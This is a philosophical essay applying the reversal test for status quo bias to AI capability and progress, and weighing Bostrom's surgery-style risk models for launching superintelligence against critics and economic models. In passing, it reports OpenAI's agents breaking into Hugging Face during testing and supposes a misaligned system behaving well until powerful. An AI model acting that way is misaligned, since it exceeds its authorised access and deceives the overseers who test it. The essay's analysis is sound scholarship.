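Arguments from autonomy are about who may choose an enhancement, not whether the results would be good, and many opponents expect them to be bad. More intelligent people might get bored more easily, compete more fiercely, invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. Nobody can predict the long-term effects of raising a whole population's intelligence, so these judgements depend partly on intuition, which may favour the status quo simply because it is familiar. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that this bias may explain much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement, and propose a way to check for it. If the check also works for AI, it may show that some of the resistance to more capable systems is only a dislike of change.

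### The evidence for status quo bias

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers gave each student either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire, then let them swap. Because the rewards were assigned at random, about half the students should have preferred the other one, yet roughly 90% kept what they had.

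Bostrom and Ord admit that this proves little alone. A student may have become fond of her mug within minutes, and it isn't irrational to keep something you are fond of. Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of them labelled as the status quo. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% preferred the other group's service.

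One likely cause is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, only 22% chose it. Nearly every large change brings losses as well as gains, so loss-averse people will tend to leave things alone.

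These experiments give us a reason to suspect bias in views about enhancement, although none of them was about enhancement. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to find out whether the suspicion is justified.

### How the test works

Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be better to lower intelligence by some equally safe method. If she says no, as nearly everyone does, she must think the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it, or at least that moving away from it in either direction would do harm. She then needs to explain why, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

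The reasoning depends on the idea of a local optimum. Write *V*(*x*) for how good the consequences are when average intelligence is *x*. The present level *x*₀ is a local optimum if, for every small step *d*,

*V*(*x*₀ − *d*) < *V*(*x*₀) and *V*(*x*₀ + *d*) < *V*(*x*₀)

On a graph, *x*₀ is then at the top of a hill. From any point on a slope, a small step in one direction is an improvement. Since a curve normally has few peaks and a great many points on its slopes, it would be a coincidence if the present level were exactly at a peak. As a case for enhancement, the argument needs four premises:

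1. The consequences depend on a quantity that can go up or down, and few of its possible values are local optima.
2. Lowering the quantity would make things worse.
3. Nobody has a good reason to think that its present value is one of the optima, or that the change itself would cost more than it gained.
4. The proposed increase is fairly small.
5. Therefore the increase would probably make things better.

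A person can oppose a change and still pass the reversal test. If a safe treatment made everyone four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes and alter buildings and vehicles, for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord accept that leaving height alone would be reasonable. The test also gives no reason to suspect status quo bias in someone who opposes an increase but would welcome a decrease. Michael Sandel seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they now have, so he can oppose genetic enhancement without treating the present amount of influence as ideal.

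The US President's Council on Bioethics was in a weaker position. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but it did not favour shorter lives and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, the Council needs to give a convincing argument for why.

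### Four answers an opponent can give

Evolution is the most natural explanation for why the present level of a trait might be the best one. An animal whose heart was much too large or too small for its body would have been less likely to survive, so the usual ratio is probably close to ideal. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument for hearts but not for intelligence. Our ancestors on the savanna did not need to read or to concentrate on abstract material for hours. Larger brains used more energy when food was scarce, and larger heads made birth more dangerous, but many people now have plenty of food and surgeons can perform caesareans. Some useful traits may need several mutations at once, which may never have occurred together. Natural selection also favours whatever spreads genes, probably including some cruelty and cheating, and this need not make anyone's life go well.

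Bostrom later developed this reply with Anders Sandberg in the essay *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They suggest that before trying an enhancement we should ask why evolution has not already produced it. The answer may be reassuring if conditions have changed since our ancestors' time, if evolution favoured something we do not value, or if engineers have tools that evolution lacked. If we can't find any such answer, the enhancement may well have a hidden drawback. For example, a drug might let people sleep two hours a night with no apparent harm. But an animal that could stay awake that long would have had more time to find food, so we should ask what the missing sleep was for. This position is more cautious than the reversal test alone suggests, since each enhancement has to pass this check separately.

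Even if the current value of a parameter is not the best, moving to a better one may be too difficult or expensive. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but it is unclear whether the United States should adopt it, given the expense of switching. Similarly, schools would have to redesign their curricula for enhanced children, and parents of ordinary intelligence might have trouble raising them. Bostrom and Ord answer that these difficulties would arise only once, while the benefits would be permanent. Schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and many parents already raise children who are cleverer than they are.

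The argument from risk is that we should not gamble on a change that might turn out very badly. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes the possibility of unexpected gains, so it favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, humour, or most of the other things we would now hate to lose. Greater intelligence might also reduce existing dangers, such as pandemics.

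Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, is not convinced by the example of the tribe. The tribe's members would probably have lived longer with modern intelligence, but he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, since people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. Bostrom and Ord can answer that understanding and art are valuable apart from the happiness they bring. That is plausible, but the reply then depends on a view about what is good in life that an opponent need not share.

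Some opponents hold a person-affecting view, which judges an act by how it affects people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, we have no reason to create cleverer people just because they would have better lives. But Bostrom and Ord point out that existing people would also benefit, for instance from a younger generation better able to cure diseases and support the elderly. The case for enhancing people who already exist is simpler. Hardly anyone would choose to become less intelligent, and if losing a little intelligence would be bad for a person, gaining a little is probably good for her. A very large gain might turn her into somebody else, but children also change enormously as they grow up, and we do not think that is bad for them.

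### The poisoned water supply

Judgements about drawbacks and risks can also be biased, so Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. In their example, a chemical has got into the water supply and is causing everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. Should they add more of the chemical to the water to prevent this?

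Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to keep the water poisoned to stop intelligence from rising. Leaving the water clean has the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned, so they argue that if one outcome is good, the other is too. The example separates two meanings of "status quo". It can mean the present level of intelligence, which people preserve by taking the therapy, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which they preserve by letting the poison fade. Someone who believes that higher intelligence is too risky, or too hard to adjust to, should want to keep the poison, but hardly anyone does.

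This is a clever argument, but the use of poison may affect readers' judgment. Most people think it is wrong to damage someone's brain whatever the consequences. Bostrom and Ord set such moral constraints aside to discuss only consequences, yet a reader who recoils from poisoning the water can't easily tell how much of her reaction comes from the constraint and how much from the value of intelligence.

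### What failing the test proves

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify the burden of proof their test imposes, that opponents can meet it in a way they overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose. Some clarification does seem necessary, because it is easy to read too much into an opponent's failure to meet the burden. If she can't explain why the present level is best, we have a reason to distrust her judgement, but this doesn't show that enhancement would be good. People often follow sensible habits they can't justify, and a biased person may still be right.

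Nordmann (2007) is more hostile in *If and Then*. According to Clarke, he compares Bostrom and Ord's use of the test to the tactics of creationists, who complain that biologists cannot absolutely prove evolution and conclude that creationism is just as well supported. Clarke seems right to reply that creationists want to avoid discussing the overwhelming evidence for evolution, whereas opponents of enhancement have no comparable body of evidence for Bostrom and Ord to avoid.

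Nordmann's broader complaint is harder to dismiss. He thinks writers on enhancement often start with an "if" about some remote technology and then treat the imagined future as a pressing moral question, which draws attention away from technologies that are already changing society. Bostrom and Ord do start with such an "if" when they ask readers to suppose that we have a medically safe and affordable way of raising intelligence.

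Capable AI already exists, so arguments about it need much less imagination, but the assumption of safety becomes a bigger problem. Doctors could in principle establish that a gene therapy was medically safe before anyone knew what a more intelligent society would be like. With AI, much of the disagreement is about whether the systems will be safe, and assuming a safe superintelligence means assuming that someone has solved alignment. Clarke distinguishes between the harmful side effects of a successful enhancement and the harm from an attempt that backfires. A misaligned AI would be an attempt that backfired, while an obedient AI that gave one company enormous power would be a success with a harmful side effect. If we assume safety, the test can address only the harmful side effects of success.

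### Would less capable AI be better?

Bostrom and Ord wrote about human beings, so what follows is an inference from their method. To run the test on AI, we would ask an opponent of further progress whether it would be better if AI systems were somewhat less capable than they are today. Many would say yes. Like Sandel, they favour a change in the opposite direction, and nothing suggests they are attached to the present level. They may be wrong, but a defender of AI has to show this by arguing about consequences. Premise 2, which is too obvious to need defending for human intelligence, is one of the main points in dispute for AI.

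The answer also depends on which ability we ask about. Bostrom and Ord allow the test to be applied to one ability at a time, such as memory or numerical skill. Few people would want AI to get worse at finding tumours in scans, but many would be glad if it got worse at breaking into company networks. An opponent who wants more of the first ability and less of the second does not prefer the status quo for either.

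Other people want to keep today's systems but go no further. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, for example, does not ask anyone to withdraw existing models. If its signatories think that losing those models would be bad, they seem to be in the same position as the President's Council. However, superintelligence would be a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less definite for very large changes. To see why, suppose that *V*(*x*) = −(*x* − 100)², which peaks at 100, and that we are now at 103, where *V* is −9. A step down of 1 is an improvement, but a step of 10 makes things worse in both directions, since *V* is −49 at 93 and −169 at 113. On this curve, a step of size *d* does harm in both directions from any point within *d*/2 of the peak. Being that close to the peak would be quite a coincidence if *d* were small, but not if it were enormous.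 So someone can consistently think that superintelligence and the loss of all present AI would both be worse than what we have.

### The present level or the present pace?

"Status quo" can mean either the current level of capability or what happens if nobody intervenes. For human intelligence, which ordinarily changes slowly, the two amount to the same thing. They conflict in AI because laboratories will keep making their models more capable unless someone intervenes, so keeping capability at its current level would require a large change in what laboratories do. Status quo bias could then favour AI development by making continued progress seem normal and a halt seem drastic.

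We can also apply the test to the pace of progress. A majority of American adults told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. They would prefer a slower pace to the present one, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of bias. It gives more reason to suspect someone who thinks that slowing down would be a mistake and that speeding up would be reckless. That person believes the present pace is about right, although it results from competition, investment and the supply of chips, and nobody chose it because it was best for the world. The test shows that they need to explain this belief, and they may have a good explanation, such as that a rival would overtake a laboratory that slowed down.

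The double reversal test is less persuasive for AI as well. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories, and the AI models that people rely on become weaker. Researchers then find a more efficient method that restores the models to their former level, and most people would want them to use it. When the factories reopen, should governments limit the use of the extra chips to keep AI from becoming more capable than it was before the earthquake? Someone who worries about more capable AI can comfortably say yes. Limiting chips doesn't injure anyone's brain, and many opponents of rapid progress already propose something similar. This supports the suspicion that the original example is persuasive partly because it involves a poison.

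### Institutions that assume human abilities

Evolution has not tuned the capability of AI systems, so an opponent can't argue that it has put that capability at the best level. The question from *The Wisdom of Nature* isn't much help either. If we ask why nobody built a more capable model earlier, the answer is usually that nobody knew how or had enough computing power, which isn't evidence of whether the model has hidden drawbacks.

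A related argument about institutions may be stronger. They developed by trial and error in a world where people were the most capable agents. Courts deter crime by threatening punishments that people fear. Security teams plan for attackers who get tired and need salaries, and elections depend on voters being able to more or less follow what their government is doing. If AI agents become more capable than people at most of these activities, the institutions may fail in ways their designers had no reason to consider.

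Bostrom and Ord set conditions for an argument from adaptation, and we can extend these conditions to institutions. An institution must have the same role now as when it adapted, there must have been enough time to find a good arrangement, and the process must have favoured what is good for people. Institutions meet these conditions only in part. Many are fairly recent, and some serve the people who run them better than everyone else. They also can't have adapted to today's level of AI, which is only a few months old. So the argument doesn't show that present capability is ideal, but it gives a reason to expect trouble when AI overtakes people in the abilities an institution depends on. That reason is independent of status quo bias, and it weakens if institutions have time to adjust.

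### Transition costs when progress has doubled

How much time they will have depends on the pace of AI research. To measure it, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier rate was already fast, since Epoch AI dates a previous speed-up to April 2024.

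Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it in the next year. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, since other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to deny once unreleased models are included. If only released models are counted, someone could still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

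Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster the researchers must be working. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and she settles on two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must increase between fourfold and ninefold. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so she raises her rough estimate to tenfold, equivalent to every researcher at Anthropic doing ten days' work each day.

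Legislatures and schools have had no comparable speed-up, and this undermines Bostrom and Ord's answer about transition costs. They could treat the costs of enhancement as one-time because they had a single change in mind. While AI keeps improving, people have to keep adjusting. Suppose a school adapts its teaching to a new generation of AI, at a cost equal to one year of the resulting benefits. If the next generation makes this work obsolete after two years, the school gains a year's benefits overall. If the pace of progress doubles and the next generation arrives after one year, the school breaks even, and at any faster pace it loses.

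In practice some of the work would remain useful, and AI can help people adjust, for example by drafting new teaching materials or repairing insecure software. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks at one company, and the rest of society mostly has to adjust to released models. Even so, transition costs give opponents of rapid AI progress a much better answer to the reversal test than they give opponents of enhancement. They support a slower pace more than a permanent halt, since people would have time to adapt if the same improvements were spread over ten years.

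The reversal test therefore does not carry over as an argument for advancing AI capabilities. Premise 2 is disputed for AI in general and looks false for some dangerous abilities. Premise 3 is doubtful because opponents can point to institutions, the burden of constant adjustment and the risk of losing control. Premise 4 is false for superintelligence.

### The same test for human intelligence

The test has a more natural use in an argument for human intelligence amplification. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a November 2025 essay by someone who works on amplification, is about whether making people much more intelligent would increase or decrease the risk that AI destroys humanity. It includes what it calls a three-line proof, though the author admits this is not really a proof. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk. It is not very plausible that the present level of human intelligence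 is the best one for avoiding the risk. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce it.

If we replace human intelligence with AI capability, the argument fails at its first line. Less capable AI probably would reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, and the essay's author, who expects that building artificial general intelligence would kill everyone, would surely agree. So a person can consistently want more intelligent people and less capable AI, even though both positions concern intelligence and appeal to the same danger.

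But the three lines are also weaker than they look when applied to human beings. The author has in mind a large increase in intelligence, and the test is least decisive about large changes. The first line is also less obvious than in Bostrom and Ord's version. They asked whether lower intelligence would be worse overall, and it clearly would be. The author considers only the danger from AI, and humans with the intelligence of *Australopithecus* would be in no such danger, because they could never build AI. A small decrease would reduce the danger only if it held back the people building AI more than the people trying to make it safe. The author grants that many extra geniuses might work on making AI more capable, but replies that a society which directs its cleverest people into such work has a problem that needs more intelligence to solve. That may be so, but the new geniuses could build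 the AI before anyone solved that problem.

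## Weighing risk against benefit, and who bears the risk

Even a change that would probably be good may not be worth the risk. In medicine, a dying patient may accept risks that a healthy person should not, because a healthy person who dies loses much more. This rule makes enhancement harder to justify than treatment at the same level of risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes close to concluding that the rule favours building superintelligence, even though most of the people in danger are healthy, because ageing and disease will otherwise kill all of them.

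### Why a dying patient may take more risk

Suppose an operation kills the patient with probability *x*. If it succeeds she can expect to live *L*₁ more years, and without it she can expect *L*₀. The operation raises her life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) · *L*₁ > *L*₀, which means *x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

A heart patient who has about six months left, or 17.5 years if surgery succeeds, would gain on average from the operation if its risk of death were below 97%. A healthy woman with 40 years ahead of her would gain on average from a drug that added five years only if its risk of death were below 11%. If the drug only improved her memory, and this made each remaining year 5% better, the limit would be just under 5%.

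Set out in steps, the reasoning behind the medical rule is:

1. Whether a risk of death is worth taking depends on what the person would lose by dying and what she would gain if the intervention worked.
2. A dying patient has little life left to lose and a lot to gain, while a healthy person has a lot to lose and usually gains less.
3. The person who runs the risk also gets the benefit, and she decides whether to run it.
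4. Therefore a dying patient may accept dangers that a healthy person should not, and an enhancement has to be safer than a treatment.

Premise 2 needs the word "usually" because the formula does not depend on whether the person is ill. A healthy person could accept as much risk as the heart patient if an enhancement offered her enough extra life, so the rule separates treatment from enhancement only while enhancements offer modest gains.

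### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. Surgery carries a large risk on a single day and offers many healthier years in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

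His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He gives the average person 40 more years without it, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

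(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful one, so that the two life expectancies are 1/*m*₀ and 1/*m*₁. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A launch is then worthwhile if (1 − *x*) · *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀, which rearranges to

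*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀)

The highest worthwhile risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, *m*₁ would be 1/60, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 33.3% if quality of life stayed the same, or 66.7% if it doubled.

It is debatable whether this makes AI a treatment rather than an enhancement. On the normal function account of health, an 80-year-old who can do what most 80-year-olds can do is healthy, and anything that let her live another 1,400 years would be an enormous enhancement. Bostrom doesn't need to settle this, because the formula is the same for treatments and enhancements. But then it should also apply to a medical procedure with the same odds. Suppose a surgeon offers healthy 33-year-olds an anti-ageing operation that kills nine in ten and gives the rest 1,400 years.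 It would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140, yet hardly anyone would agree to it, and no hospital would allow it. Either nearly everyone is far too cautious, or life expectancy alone is a poor guide to such choices.

The second explanation seems more likely, and Bostrom partly accepts it. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. In an online discussion of the paper, he also denied that the simple model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy still rises at risks up to that level, and his later models include some of what it omits.

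### How long to wait

A patient can sometimes postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom models this by assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction *g* each year. If the risk is *p*₀ today and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

When the logarithm is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. The first year of waiting removes five percentage points of risk, while each person has only about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Later years remove less risk. After 9.4 years, the launch still has about a 19% chance of killing everyone, but waiting longer would do more harm than good.

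This formula also shows a weakness in the comparison with surgery. The heart patient and the average person can both multiply their remaining life by 35, so both have a limit of 97%. But the heart patient has six months left, and if her operation had a 50% risk that fell by a tenth each year, she should have it immediately. The average person, facing the same falling risk, should wait more than nine years. Humanity as a whole is more like a patient whose disease will take 40 years to kill her, and a doctor would seldom rush such a patient into dangerous surgery.

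The later models add three complications. The table shows the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for an initial risk of 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People discount future years at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
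| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life because it is further away. It has a large effect here because nearly all of the benefit is far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking therefore falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting can favour delay, but it can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person wants that better life to start sooner.

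Bostrom represents risk aversion by making each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before. He takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics, and it is fairly weak. It implies that a person would accept a 50% chance of immediate death if the other outcome were living about 2.6 times her remaining lifespan. Most people would probably refuse that gamble, in which case the model understates their caution.

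### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In these models safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and before they deploy it widely, since researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one version, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the two periods of fastest progress and leaves a risk of about 26%.

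This is the basis of his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down while they scale it up and deploy it. In many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI sooner than by default, partly because the period of rapid safety progress then begins sooner. On this view, a laboratory that delays training a new model, as Anthropic has done, pauses at a less useful time than one that trains the model and delays its deployment.

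The advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause before launch assumes that the system is safe during the pause, because in the model a catastrophe can happen only at launch. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and a more capable system might do much worse during a pause meant for studying it. If so, some of the risk begins as soon as the system is capable enough, and hurrying towards AGI brings that risk forward.

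Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. Research might move to less scrupulous developers, chips might accumulate and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers that a laboratory ahead of its competitors use its lead to pause for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

The best time to launch superintelligence would be later if people found another way to live longer. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to see it. Life extension is one of the main goals of human enhancement, so success there would weaken the case for hurrying AI. Bostrom treats this as one scenario among several and does not estimate its probability.

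### Who is missing from the calculation

All of these results concern people alive now. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether AI systems might have moral status. Including future generations could change the answer completely. He notes that his earlier work showed that even very long delays could be best if they lowered the risk of extinction.

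The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this restriction infuriating. He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing ahead and then, when challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has replied to similar criticism online that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers routinely study one part at a time. He admits that people may quote the paper misleadingly.

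Such an exercise is legitimate, and the paper states its restriction at the start and in its conclusion. But the comparison with surgery depends on that restriction, because when a patient dies in surgery, other people go on living and having children.

Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. Bostrom replies that the paper does consider concern for relatives. He argues that its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He accepts that many people also want the world not to end, but has postponed that issue to a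 separate analysis of extinction risk.

Bostrom adds that governments behave more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. In his model, a modest concern for them changes the result. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 cuts the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%, but lowers the life expectancy of people now alive by roughly a tenth, from about 910 years to about 813. Nearly a fifth of the people now alive would die between the two dates. That is a substantial sacrifice, but many people would think it worth making to improve humanity's chance of survival.

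### Killing most people to lengthen a few lives

A reader of the paper raised another objection, based on a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose a technology would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so under the simple model the technology is worth using. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. Yet the model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies, which seems even worse, because nobody would be left to have children or rebuild.

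Bostrom denied that the model shows what is acceptable, and he gave two other replies. He said that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. He also said that the lottery leads to extremely unequal outcomes, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

The first reply is more useful to a government that declines to ban superintelligence than to a laboratory that launches it, since the laboratory would be creating the danger itself. The reply about equality is weak when the risk is extinction, because very few people would prefer everyone's death to the survival of 3%, even though everyone's death is an equal outcome.

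Still, the objection would go too far if it condemned every risk that a policy imposes on the public. Health officials can reasonably run a vaccination programme whose side effects may kill one person in a million, although they could not reasonably pick out those people and kill them. So comparing a risk with deliberate killing does not show that the risk is unacceptable, but it does show that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify risking everyone's life.

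### One operation for everyone

A launch of superintelligence would expose everyone to the same risk, even though people have very different life expectancies. Under the general formula, with a 3% discount rate and no change in quality of life, a person who expects to live five more years should accept any risk below about 87%, while someone who expects 70 more years should accept at most 31%. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore be worthwhile for the first person but not for the second.

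Bostrom recognises this conflict. Other things being equal, people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch, so he argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner. One objection is that a person who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life. He answers that old age now seems less worth having mainly because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

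He is probably right that old people have as much reason as anyone to want more life. But medicine does not let a dying patient endanger other people to save herself. She may try an experimental drug that will probably kill her, though not one that could start an epidemic. Her poor prospects give her a reason to risk her own life, but they do not remove healthy people's claim not to be put at risk without some legitimate public authorisation. Häggström wants at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

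The risks are also correlated, so people would survive or die together. If eight billion people each had a separate operation with a 10% risk of death, about 800 million would die and about 7.2 billion would almost certainly survive. A 10% chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but it could leave no survivors. Separate operations also let doctors correct their estimate of the risk, which nobody could do after a failed launch. If a new procedure killed 20 of its first 100 patients when its inventors had predicted five, hospitals would stop using it.

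Bostrom has a partial answer, because he allows that superintelligence may arrive through many incremental deployments. In another of his models, developers test the system repeatedly and launch it only if the results are good enough. Smaller deployments and tests can reveal some problems in time. However, the tests in his model are crude, because a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. A misaligned system might also behave well until it was powerful enough for its behaviour to matter.

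Finally, extinction rules out every later choice. Bostrom and Ord answered the argument from risk by arguing that uncertainty includes unexpected gains as well as losses. But a society that waits can still get most of those gains later. People who die in the meantime miss them, and at 170,000 deaths a day, that is about 62 million people a year. So waiting also does irreversible harm, but it leaves other people alive to decide again when they know more.

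### Growth, longer lives and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents an economic model in which AI makes people richer without making them live longer. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing it is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more, and they should stop using the AI when it is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be about 12% from the start, and they should never use the AI.

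How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, consumption can raise a person's well-being only up to a limit. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run about a 4% risk of extinction.

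In a second model, Jones assumes that AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people first adopt it. If AI only speeds up growth, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9% when *γ* is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. In a later lecture, Jones (2025) explains that what matters to each person is the total risk of dying, whether from cancer or because of AI.

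Jones is not writing about enhancement, but his results closely match the medical rule. They justify only a small risk of death for extra wealth when people already live well, which is like enhancement, but a much larger risk for preventing deaths, which is like treatment. Bostrom's high limits therefore depend on the claim that superintelligence would greatly lengthen life, and a laboratory whose system would mainly make people richer cannot rely on them.

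Jones finds that giving future generations more weight lowers the limit on acceptable risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but can raise it above 90% if it does. His model assumes a fixed birth rate, so longer lives mean more people alive at any time, and every later generation benefits. But this result assumes a choice between launching the system now and never launching it. If people could launch a safer system in 30 years, nearly all of those later generations would get the same long lives, so waiting is in their interest. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. He also notes that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the limits.

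Jones (2025) bases his estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* on the value American officials place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The right amount to spend on AI safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of Jones's scenarios, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

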